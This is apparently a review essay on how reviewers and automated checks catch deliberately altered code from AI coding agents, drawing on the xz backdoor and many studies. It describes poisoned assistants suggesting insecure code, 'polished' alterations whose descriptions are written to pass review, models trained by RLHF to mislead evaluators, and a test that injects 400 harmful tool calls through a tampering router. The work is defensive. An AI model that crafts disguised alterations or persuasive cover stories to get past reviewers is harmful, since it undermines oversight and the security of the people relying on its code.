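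The backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, got past code review. In early 2024, two releases contained hidden code that could give an attacker access through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine. The person responsible, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project for about two years and had become one of the maintainers trusted to review other people's changes.

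Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in the xz compression library while measuring performance. He noticed that SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered some odd error messages from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to the library and published his findings on the oss-security mailing list on March 29, 2024.

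Reading the diffs more carefully might not have caught the harmful code. As Freund explained, it was hidden in binary test files, which a diff doesn't show as readable lines, and the script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the repository. The changes also came with sensible explanations. When Jia Tan replaced the test files, Tan wrote in the accompanying message that the new ones came from a fixed random seed so that they would be easier to reproduce. A reviewer who compared that message with the change would have seen new test files, as described.

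Freund read the code closely only after slow logins gave him a reason to. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a backdoor that slows nothing down gives nobody a reason to look and would not be among the known cases.

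## How the belief that an AI wrote the code changes the reading

The reviewers in those experiments had no reason to think that a machine had written the code. Someone reviewing an agent's work usually knows that one did, which could make them more or less careful. One form of carelessness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) summarizes older research on automation in general, which found that people tend to trust a tool this way more when it performs well on average, making its occasional failures harder to notice. An altered response from an otherwise good agent would be such a failure.

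Reviewers miss plenty of flaws in human-written code too, so missing one in AI-written code isn't enough to show automation bias. To test for it cleanly, researchers would show everyone the same code, tell only some of them that an AI wrote it, and count how many in each group find the flaw. The studies in this section each cover part of that test. Some vary the label and record where people look, while others give people an AI assistant and check how secure the resulting code is.

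### Longer looks at labeled code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labeling code as AI-written changes how developers read it. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, which came from pre-October 2021 versions of two open-source projects, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of an invented assistant called CodeForgeAI. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code itself can't explain any difference in how participants read labeled and unlabeled passages.

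An eye tracker recorded fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between them. Total fixation time shows how long someone studied a passage. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants looked longer at code labeled as AI-written. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage and about 5 seconds, or 33%, for six lines with nested conditions. It made almost no difference for very short passages. Saccades stayed about 100 pixels long. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labeled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, although many said in interviews that they had been more thorough.

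The experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped anyone find faults. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether participants found them, and told participants that their performance would not be assessed. An older eye-tracking study that the paper cites found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. That is weak evidence that extra time helps, because people may also have looked longer at bugs they had already noticed.

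The conclusion about thoroughness is also a bit stronger than the data support. A reviewer who reads the same lines twice at the same pace would show more fixation time and unchanged saccades, and might catch the problem on the second reading.

Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, so some of the extra time may have come from the highlighting or the prompt. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and kept looking back and forth between the prompt and the code. Seven used it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both.

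In the pagination fix, a reader who treats the prompt as a requirement may well ask why a request about a repeated order led to a change in the page size. If they treat the prompt as documentation instead, they start out believing, correctly, that the code fixes a repeated order, and may not look for anything else.

Most participants (20 of 32) said they judged labeled and unlabeled code by the same criteria. The other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and concentrated on style and consistency, whereas those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Either group could overlook the missing page limit, because it isn't a matter of style and a reader who checks the repair's logic will find that the order no longer repeats.

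A game developer said in an interview that when a person writes strangely complex code, there is probably a reason for it, but the same code from an AI just looks strange. This suggests that labeling code as AI-written could help, since a reviewer who thinks this way is less likely to excuse an unexplained edit. But a polished alteration comes with an explanation, which the reviewer would also have to distrust.

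### Other labels and where people look

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) compared how people read patches presented as human-written or machine-generated. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers who believed a patch was automated shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. The length of the saccades did not differ significantly. Checking the tests is sensible when a machine wrote the patch, but it wouldn't reveal the missing limit in the pagination fix.

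Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied developers who were checking and repairing code from GitHub Copilot. According to a summary by Khojah and colleagues, developers who knew that a language model had written the code searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments. This seems a good habit for catching ordinary mistakes, but it may not expose a polished alteration, because whoever made it may also have rewritten the comments to match the code.

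Labels change where people look, but not necessarily what they decide. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six patches to a Java charting program. The labels described the author as a senior or more junior developer and the patch as high or low priority. None of them concerned AI.

Participants paid more attention to the relevant parts of the code when the author was supposedly senior. But the author's supposed seniority made no statistically significant difference to how often they judged patches correctly (68% for the senior author, 65% for the junior) or accepted them (54% and 57%). High priority made participants spend 449 seconds on a patch instead of 406. Their accuracy was also higher, at 70% instead of 63%, but that difference could be due to chance.

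The experiment included only 222 reviews, so it could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. Some caution is also needed because a few sentences in the paper describe a different experiment, in which participants worked with Copilot or a peer. The paper is still a useful warning against assuming that changes in gaze mean changes in detection.

### Insecure suggestions from early assistants

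Two studies from 2023 measured the security of the code itself. Their assistants were much weaker than current coding agents, so the rates of insecure code are limited evidence about today's tools, but the way people handled the suggestions may still be informative.

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, began with a survey of 238 people, most of them students. They asked about completion tools, which continue what a developer is typing, and generation tools, which write code from a description. About 51% said they always or often trusted code from completion tools, but only 12% said so of generation tools. Participants who gave reasons for distrust mostly cited bugs and code that didn't do what they wanted, and only three participants mentioned security.

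The researchers then gave 30 professional developers three small Python tasks. Ten developers had a completion tool, ten had a generation tool, and ten had no AI tool but could search the web. The participants did not know that the researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code. The table shows how many people in each group submitted code with each flaw, with the number whose flaw came from the tool's suggestion in parentheses.

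| Flaw | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

Depending on the flaw, 70% to 90% of the developers with the generation tool kept the insecure suggestion, compared with 30% to 40% of those with the completion tool. This is the opposite of what the survey would suggest, since respondents said they trusted generation tools less. The survey and the laboratory study had different participants, so the results don't contradict each other, but general distrust of a tool evidently doesn't guarantee that people will reject its code.

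The generation tool seems to have made a big difference for the weak encryption mode. Eight of the ten solutions written with it were insecure, compared with one of nine in the group that had no AI tool. The tool made no difference for SQL injection, since nine of the ten people without it wrote the same kind of flaw themselves. The nine who accepted the flaw from the tool may therefore not have been any less careful.

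The lower rate for completion also doesn't show that those users read more closely. Most of them started by searching the web, and half copied and pasted what they found. The tool made no suggestions for pasted code, so these developers avoided some insecure suggestions without having to judge them.

Participants in Oh and colleagues' generation group do seem to have checked the code too little. They skimmed the suggested code, mainly for its logic, and submitted it once it produced the expected output. Four of the ten weren't confident they understood it. Security experts did not clearly do better than the others, and several said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the available time. One developer who rejected the insecure command had decided to work out her own solution first. She said if she went straight to the tool, she would end up thinking its answer was the only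 one.

But none of the groups received the same insecure code from a person. Developers might have accepted a snippet from a colleague or a website just as readily. The study shows that people kept bad suggestions from an AI, but it can't show how much of this was because the suggestions came from an AI.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) also measured confidence. Their 47 participants, mostly students, worked on five security-related tasks, 33 with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 without. The group with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks. On a database task, 36% of that group left an SQL injection flaw, compared with 7% of the others. Across all tasks, after adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance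 (p = 0.056).

On every task, participants with the assistant also rated their own answers as more secure on average. Within that group, those with insecure answers tended to trust the assistant more. On a task about restricting access to files, participants with insecure solutions rated their trust at 4.0 out of 5, while those with secure solutions rated it at 1.5. The second figure comes from only about four people, and solving the task securely may have led them to distrust the assistant.

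Other early studies were less worrying. According to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues found at most a 10% increase in critical security bugs, and one by Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved security on harder problems.

### Secure coding with more recent assistants

Mousavi and colleagues ran an experiment in which 44 professional developers used ready-made Java libraries for two security tasks: opening an encrypted connection to a server, and letting a program access a Gmail account with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without AI. The researchers told everyone that they would evaluate the code for both correctness and security.

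No one produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, for instance, nobody made the program check that the certificate belonged to the intended server. Copilot helped people get working code. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

This result provides very little evidence about automation bias. Because everyone failed in both conditions, the experiment can't show whether the assistant made anyone less careful. "Fully secure" was also a demanding standard, since a single missing protection was enough to fail.

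The self-assessments are more informative. After each task, participants rated whether they had solved it securely. For the 44 solutions written without AI, 8 developers recognized that theirs was insecure, compared with 3 who used Copilot. The difference suggests more overconfidence with Copilot, but Copilot had no statistically significant effect on the ratings. Most participants didn't realize their code was insecure, with or without Copilot.

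Few participants asked Copilot about security either, and only two clearly did so unprompted. One of them got it to correct code that trusted every certificate. The researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved chats. Copilot then replaced an outdated or unspecified encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases, but it missed several problems in the Gmail task entirely. Part of the failure therefore came from participants not asking. The study's version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, so its specific successes and failures are already out of date.

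To study how developers' habits are changing, Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched 14 of them do a coding task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main conclusion is that developers' security thinking has moved from writing code to reviewing it. A developer who asks an AI for a function no longer has to decide, line by line, what to do with each input, and sees how the code handles them only afterwards, if they look.

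In interviews, most engineers rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and some compared it to a junior colleague whose work needs checking. But only 2 of the 14 caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the generated code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and its answer included one he hadn't thought of.

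The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still had problems. They had just been interviewed about security, which should have made the subject hard to forget. At least 12 of the 14 didn't mention security in their first prompts, though the paper is inconsistent about whether any did.

Two out of 14 is 14%, which is within the 3% to 21% range for uninstructed reviewers looking at less familiar flaws in human-written code. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. Still, ordinary inattention to security would be enough to explain the result, without any effect specific to AI.

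One participant blamed the tools, saying that he had become lazy with AI, no longer read code line by line, and gave security less priority. Another was satisfied with his result for the study but said he wouldn't accept it at work. Laboratory results may therefore make developers look more careless than they are at work, though participants may also exaggerate how careful they are there.

### When developers trust the code and when they scrutinize it

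This evidence can be read to mean either that developers trust AI-written code too much or that they scrutinize it more than other code. Both readings are probably right in some cases, and the studies that support them put participants in different situations.

People scrutinized code more closely when their job was to review someone else's change and they could see which parts an AI had supposedly written. Participants in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues had nothing to build and no reason to want the code finished. The increase in scrutiny was larger for complex passages.

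The people who accepted code without much checking had asked for it themselves and needed it to complete a task. They often checked only whether the program worked, which was easy to test. Time pressure made this worse, and unfamiliar subjects such as encryption probably did too, since many participants couldn't have said what was wrong with the suggestion.

This account of the differences is partly guesswork, because the studies also differed in their tools, tasks and measures. A reviewer can also do both. Someone may look at AI-written code for 60% longer and spend all of the extra time checking whether it does what the prompt asked, which the pagination fix does.

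A developer working with a coding agent is mostly in the second position. They asked for the fix, they want the order to stop repeating, and the tests pass. The colleague who reviews the pull request is closer to the first position and may be more likely to question the change to the page size. But the colleague has less information, and extra suspicion only helps if it leads to a question about security. Bappy and colleagues summarize an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often accepted insecure suggestions from a manipulated ChatGPT, including the use of MD5. Security prompts and guidelines reduced this. Asking reviewers of human-written code to look for security problems also helped, so the same instruction is worth giving to reviewers of an agent's code.

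The colleague may also not know that an agent was involved, if the developer submits its work under their own name. Some participants told Khojah and colleagues that they read pull requests from familiar or more senior colleagues less thoroughly. A reviewer who trusts the developer would then extend that trust to the agent's code, without any extra caution about AI. A note on the pull request saying which parts the agent wrote, with the original prompt available, would at least give the reviewer a reason to be suspicious and something to check the code against.

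## Comparing the change with its description and with the request

A reviewer can check an agent's code against its description or against the request that prompted it. The description is nearly always available, but anyone who altered the code could have reworded the description too. The developer wrote the request before the agent produced anything, so altering the agent's response doesn't change the developer's own copy of the request. However, a colleague reviewing the code often has to ask the developer for that copy.

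### How often descriptions and code disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in public GitHub projects. They used an automatic score between 0 and 1, where a low value means that the description fits the code badly:

s = 0.3 s_s + 0.4 s_f + 0.3 s_t

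The term s_s measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. s_f measures whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, were changed, and s_t measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a strong mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below that.

Two of the researchers read 600 of the pull requests to check the score. Of those the score flagged, 74.2% were misaligned (its precision), and it found 54.8% of all the misaligned ones (its recall, or hit rate). These percentages fit a sample with 42 misaligned pull requests, where the score caught 23, missed 19 and raised 8 false alarms. The 1.7% is therefore a rough figure, and the true share could well be higher. The count also treats partly aligned descriptions as aligned, so a description that covers only one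 of two edits might not be counted as misaligned.

Both versions of the pagination fix would probably pass. The description and the change are both short, the description mentions no tests or documentation that the agent left untouched, and the word "fix" suits a bug fix. To find the missing limit, a reviewer would need to compare individual lines with the description, which the score doesn't do.

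The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests into eight types. The most common, at 45.4%, was a description that listed changes the code didn't contain. This is a nuisance, but it is only weak evidence of tampering. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and an unexplained edit like the one in the first version of the pagination fix would belong to this type. A further 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text.

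### Do maintainers reject mismatched pull requests?

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the change and 80.0% of the others. This suggests that they notice mismatches and hold them against the change.

But much of the gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Maintainers accepted only 8 of those 234, or 3.4%. With Copilot excluded, Gong and colleagues' counts give an acceptance rate of about 62% (107 of 172) for mismatched pull requests and about 83% for those without a strong mismatch. The gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20.

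Many of Copilot's mismatches were probably unfinished work. In 74.0% of its classified cases, the pull request described changes that weren't there. The paper recommends that reviewers check that the diff isn't empty and look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). A maintainer who closes an empty pull request hasn't done the kind of checking that would catch an alteration. Mismatched pull requests received fewer reviews on average (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments, which is consistent with unfinished work, although the paper classes both differences as negligible in size.

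Some of the remaining gap may be real. OpenAI's Codex opened 128 of the other 172 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted 62.5% of them, compared with 87.2% of its other pull requests. The other three agents show smaller differences in the same direction, but they had only 44 mismatched pull requests among them, so those differences could easily be due to chance. The association between mismatch and acceptance also remained after adjusting for the agent, task type and size of the change.

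The data are observational, so they can't show that the mismatch caused the rejections. An agent that loses track of the task could write both a bad description and bad code, and the maintainer may have objected only to the code. The paper's other main result, that mismatched pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge instead of 16.0, is also uncertain. Its breakdowns by agent and by task cover 112 of the 115 mismatched requests that maintainers merged, and those 112 took about 34 hours on average. The other three seem to have been slow enough to raise the average to 55.8.

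Maintainers merged most of the mismatched pull requests from agents other than Copilot. The score flagged some of these wrongly, and a poor description doesn't make the code unsafe. Even so, the merges are a reason to doubt that a mismatch makes reviewers more wary, which is one step in the argument from consistency.

### What a matching description is worth

Agents usually describe their changes about as well as people do. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They measured how similar each description was to its diff, first by shared vocabulary and then by meaning, using language models that represent text as numbers. Agents scored slightly higher on every measure. On one of the meaning-based measures, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93.

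On that measure, three-quarters of all descriptions scored above 0.90, and one missing line would hardly change the result, so the scores are little help in judging any particular description. Gong and colleagues tried a different model of this kind as a mismatch detector. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, but in the sample they had read themselves, only 8.3% of its flags were correct.

In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found more mixed results. They compared the messages attached to individual commits, the smaller steps that make up a pull request, with messages that another model had generated from the code. Agents' messages had a median similarity of 0.72, against 0.68 for people's. People did slightly better at summarizing the whole pull request, at 0.88 against 0.86. However, this second comparison was between the pull request's description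 and its commit messages, and didn't involve the code. Someone who polishes an alteration can rewrite both texts so that they match.

All three studies drew on the same collection of pull requests. Pham and Ghaleb report that the agent-written ones date from December 2024 to July 2025. Newer agents may write better descriptions, which would make it even more common for a description to match its change.

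Nearly all honest changes match their descriptions, and so do polished alterations. A match therefore barely changes the probability that someone has tampered with the code.

A mismatch between a change and its description is more informative, but it is still weak evidence of an alteration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 change in 1,000 is altered and that half of the altered changes have a description that doesn't fit. If 1.7% of honest changes also have a description that doesn't fit, then about 1 mismatch in 35 is an alteration. The other 34 come from careless agents. It makes sense to ask about a mismatch, but a team that treated each one as an attack would soon stop doing so.

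### Claims that a patch is about security

A description can also influence a reviewer by making the change sound trustworthy. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, tested a very short claim of this kind, a label attributing a patch to a security tool. Their 72 participants, all master's students, reviewed patches that automated repair tools had produced for seven real vulnerabilities in Java projects. All the patches passed the available tests, but many were wrong.

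In the first phase, participants rated each patch as correct, partially correct or wrong, and chose one to adopt for each vulnerability. By the paper's counts for individual patches, they rejected about 67% of the wrong ones (the hit rate) and 56% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate), so they did only a little better than someone who rejects patches at random. A summary figure in the paper gives the hit rate as 43%, which doesn't match those counts. The paper concludes that reviewers recognize wrong patches more easily than correct ones, but the participants called most patches of both kinds wrong.

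In the second phase, the researchers told participants which patches supposedly came from a security tool and let them change their choices. One group saw true labels, while the other saw the label falsely applied to patches from a general-purpose tool. In both groups, more people adopted the labeled patches than before, whether or not those patches were correct. In the group with true labels, 17 of the switches were from a correct patch to a wrong one.

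The experiment had no group that reconsidered its choices without new information, so some people might have switched anyway, but a second look alone wouldn't explain why the choices moved toward the labeled patches. For two of the vulnerabilities, every patch offered was wrong, so anyone who switched could only pick another wrong one. Also, 58% of participants had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, so a hint about the source may have been the best evidence they had.

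The result is relevant to polished alterations because a label takes so little effort to write. If the pagination fix were labeled "harden parameter handling", a reviewer might be less inclined to question the deleted limit than if it were labeled "simplify". The group with false labels switched at least as readily as the group with true ones, though the study was too small to determine whether the groups differed.

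### Do better explanations get wrong code accepted?

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on longer explanations. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result, and the program reports an error if it isn't. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that a language model had written, and asked whether each assertion was right. Some assertions had no comment. Others had a comment that either described the assertion exactly or asked for too much, left something out, or both.

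Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, a false-alarm rate of 26%. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. They took 97 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds when they caught the problem.

The comments didn't help overall, not even the exact ones, and incomplete comments seem to have done harm. People who saw an incomplete comment judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% for people who saw no comment, yet their confidence was significantly higher (4.25 versus 3.99). The paper treats the drop in accuracy relative to no comment as anecdotal, though accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments.

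The description of the second version of the pagination fix resembles an incomplete comment. "Simplify parameter handling" is accurate but doesn't mention the limit. If the result carries over to code review, such a description might leave a reviewer worse off than having none, and more certain of the verdict. It may not carry over, because judging one assertion about a small function is different from reviewing a diff, and the comments in the experiment weren't written to persuade anyone.

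*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied output that a model had learned to make convincing through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for output that people rate highly. People with limited time judged the model's work from before and after this training. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs written by the original model and 47.9% of those written by the trained one.

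The students saw only a problem and a program, so this result is not evidence about persuasive explanations, though people often cite it that way. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that the students wrote. In a separate task that did include persuasive prose, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, presented with an argument for that answer. Approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training setup and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable.

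Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in how the model was trained. In the story task, the training software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge that assigned the rewards did not receive the story. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and may have learned to sound right instead. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the two setups, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original effect disappeared. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off.

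The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It does less to weaken the finding that matters for code review, that hurried people approved more wrong answers when the arguments for them were better. The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study. Whether a model would learn to mislead by accident also matters little here, because someone who polishes an alteration is deliberately seeking approval. But the evidence for prose comes from questions about stories, and applying it to code takes some guesswork.

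Similarly, *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which language models' answers to programming questions often contained errors, but users sometimes preferred them because they were well written. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were wrong.

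None of these experiments tested this directly by giving two groups the same altered code, one with a plain description and the other with a polished one. Together, their results make it likely that a good explanation somewhat increases the acceptance of bad code, but they don't support a specific estimate of the increase.

### Starting from the request

If descriptions can mislead, a reviewer should form a view of the change before reading its description. This probably goes against habit. When Kaufman and colleagues asked ten programmers to think aloud, the programmers read the documentation or comment first in 31 of 50 cases and the code first in only 7. The researchers didn't compare how accurate programmers were with each order, so the case for the following procedure rests mostly on which text an attacker can change.

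1. From the original request, write down which files and which behaviors should change.
2. Read the diff before the description, and tick off each change that the list covers.
3. List every change that the request doesn't explain, including the ones that look harmless.
4. Read the description, and look for a reason for each item on that second list.

In the pagination example, the request was to fix the repeated order, so the reviewer expects a change to the code that handles order requests, and perhaps a new test. The only change in behavior should be that each order now appears once.

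The diff changes two lines. One corrects the arithmetic, as the reviewer expected, so they tick it off. The other removes the limit of 100 orders per page, which has nothing to do with a repeated order, so they add it to the second list. The reviewer can't yet tell the two versions of the fix apart, because they haven't looked at the part that differs.

The description in the first version, "Fix repeated order at page boundaries", gives no reason for deleting the limit, so the reviewer asks for one.

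In the second version, the description adds "simplify parameter handling". A reviewer who read the description first would have expected a change to the parameters, found one, and quite possibly moved on. A reviewer who already had a list of the changes would ask why fixing a repeated order requires the server to accept any page size. "Simplify" only names the kind of edit, and an adequate answer would have to cover what happens when somebody asks for 10,000 orders, so the page-size change stays on the list.

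A polished description can still mislead the reviewer at the fourth step. If the description had said that another component now enforces the limit, a busy reviewer might have accepted that and crossed the item off. The explanation has to be one the reviewer can check, and the reviewer has to check it.

### Where the procedure fails

Too many changes fit a vague request. If the developer had written "clean up the order code", removing a limit would count as cleaning up, and the second list would be empty. This may be a common problem with maintenance work, which often has no precise goal. Descriptions of such work are also the least reliable, since Gong and colleagues found the highest mismatch rates in chores (4.0%) and refactoring (3.5%), which restructures code and should not change its behavior. For refactoring, the reviewer can at least write "no behavior should change" and list every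 exception. For other vague requests, the best remedy is to ask the developer what they wanted before looking at the code.

The procedure also produces false alarms, because a sound fix often needs a change that nobody thought to request. The items on the second list are therefore questions, and most will have ordinary explanations. The work is manageable for a typical change, since the median agent pull request that Pham and Ghaleb examined touched 3 files and 90 lines. Few people would finish the list for a change to 60 files, and asking for the change in smaller pieces would be more sensible.

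If the agent copies the developer's request into the pull request, whoever altered the code could also have altered the copy, for example by adding "and simplify the parameters". The developer should therefore paste in the request personally or link to the original bug report. Even then, an innocent edit will look suspicious if the developer has forgotten a later message in the session that widened the task.

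The worst case is an alteration inside the lines that the reviewer expects to change. Suppose the limit stays in place, but the corrected arithmetic now mishandles a negative page number and returns orders the customer shouldn't see. The change to that line fits the request, and its description as a fix for page boundaries is true, so the reviewer ticks it off in step 2. Comparing the line with either text shows only that it belongs in the change. To find out whether it is safe, the reviewer has to work out what it does with unusual input, or run it with a page number of −1.

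## Running tests, scanners and AI reviewers

Running the corrected arithmetic with a page number of −1 can expose a fault that reading would miss. Many projects automatically run hundreds of small tests like this on every proposed change, along with scanners and, increasingly, an AI reviewer. A developer who sees them all pass will probably read the diff with less suspicion.

The value of a pass depends on what the tool examines. Tests run the program, scanners search its text for known mistakes, allowlists compare names with an approved list, and AI reviewers try to interpret changes. The first three won't catch the missing page limit unless someone has set them up to check for it.

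### Tests

A test runs part of a program with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one, so it only catches errors in behavior that someone thought to specify. In the pagination fix, a test that requests 10,000 orders would expose the missing limit, but someone would have had to write that test, most likely when adding the limit.

Developers can't count on the agent to write the missing tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* raises the possibility that agents leave the code paths they add untested, and an agent fixing a repeated order has no obvious reason to test the page size. Whoever altered the code could also have altered the tests that came with it, so running the old version's tests on the new code helps by restoring any test that the change deleted.

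Passing carefully chosen tests doesn't guarantee that code is correct. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined 14,446 agent-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Of these, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a stricter set of tests. Some of the stricter tests demand details that the bug report never mentions, so the share of patches that are wrong may be lower. Deliberate alterations would presumably pass more often than these unintentional errors, since whoever makes them has reason to keep the tests passing.

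### Scanners

A scanner, or static analyzer, reads code without running it and reports places that match a known kind of weakness. Bandit and Semgrep mostly match patterns in the structure of the code. CodeQL can also trace data across functions, such as from a web request to a database command.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) had three models write Python programs and compared scanners' alarms with separate security checks. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks built around common weaknesses, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. Many of those weaknesses have no pattern that a scanner could match. Scanners do much better on flaws that have one, so a hit rate measured on one set of flaws is a poor guide to the hit rate on another.

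A clean scan is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. On a second benchmark, the researchers had the models repair their code using the scanners' alarms. The share of programs that worked and raised no alarms rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the benchmark's separate security check confirmed a significant improvement in only 2. In many cases, the repaired code had probably stopped matching the patterns the scanners look for without becoming safe.

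Scanners also raise many false alarms. On a third benchmark, the most frequent alarm concerned a network setting that the task explicitly required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave the task priority. *QASecClaw* (2026) reports that an AI filter reduced Semgrep's false alarms on a standard benchmark from 560 to 64, while the share of real flaws found fell by 3.1%.

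In the pagination fix, the new code passes a number to a database query, as web services normally do. A check has been removed, but a scanner that examines only the new version has nothing to match. A team could write its own rule that every page size must go through the function that caps it. That would catch the alteration and cover places where nobody had written a test, but somebody has to think of the rule beforehand.

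### Allowlists

An allowlist names the web domains and software packages that an agent may use, and the harness blocks any command that uses others. The check is fast and no explanation can change its result, but it covers few kinds of harm. The pagination edit contacts no website and installs nothing, so an allowlist would not block it. A domain on the list can also host harmful files, particularly if it is a code-sharing site where anyone can publish.

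The permission rules in coding agents have a similar gap. They can block a command, a file path or a domain, but *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) points out that no permission pattern inspects content. A developer can use these rules to stop the agent from opening a certain file, but not to stop it from removing a safety limit from a file it is allowed to edit.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could flag the removal of a limit in a fix for repeated orders, because it compares what the code does with the task. Whether it does so depends on what information it is given and how its instructions define a defect.

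In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize code and found that the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a model reported fewer of these than the model alone.

### Four hundred harmful actions

Fu and colleagues tested an allowlist and four AI reviewers on the same harmful actions. They inserted each of 400 harmful tool calls, most of them shell commands, at a random turn in recorded sessions of three real bug-fixing tasks, with one call per session. This gave 1,200 runs per safeguard at each level of alteration, from L1 (the crudest) to L4 (the subtlest).

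The researchers also ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with no added safeguard. The agents blocked no harmful actions in any of the ten permission settings tested. Some of those settings include a built-in AI reviewer, but its requests passed through the same router that was altering the responses. At L1, task success fell slightly, and sessions grew by only 0.3 to 2.1 turns on average.

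In the main comparison, the AI reviewers had their own connection to their model's provider, so the router couldn't interfere with them. Each reviewer received a summary of the task, the recent tool calls and the pending one. A quick first stage leaned strongly toward blocking, and a second stage examined what the first had flagged more closely. The table shows the percentage of harmful actions that each safeguard blocked and, in parentheses, the share of blocked actions that were harmless.

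| Safeguard | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9 (35.5) | 44.1 (29.7) | 31.1 (43.9) | 30.8 (43.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 (21.1) | 48.3 (24.9) | 41.8 (24.0) | 39.8 (25.9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1 (9.0) | 42.4 (13.9) | 41.5 (12.9) | 39.1 (14.3) |
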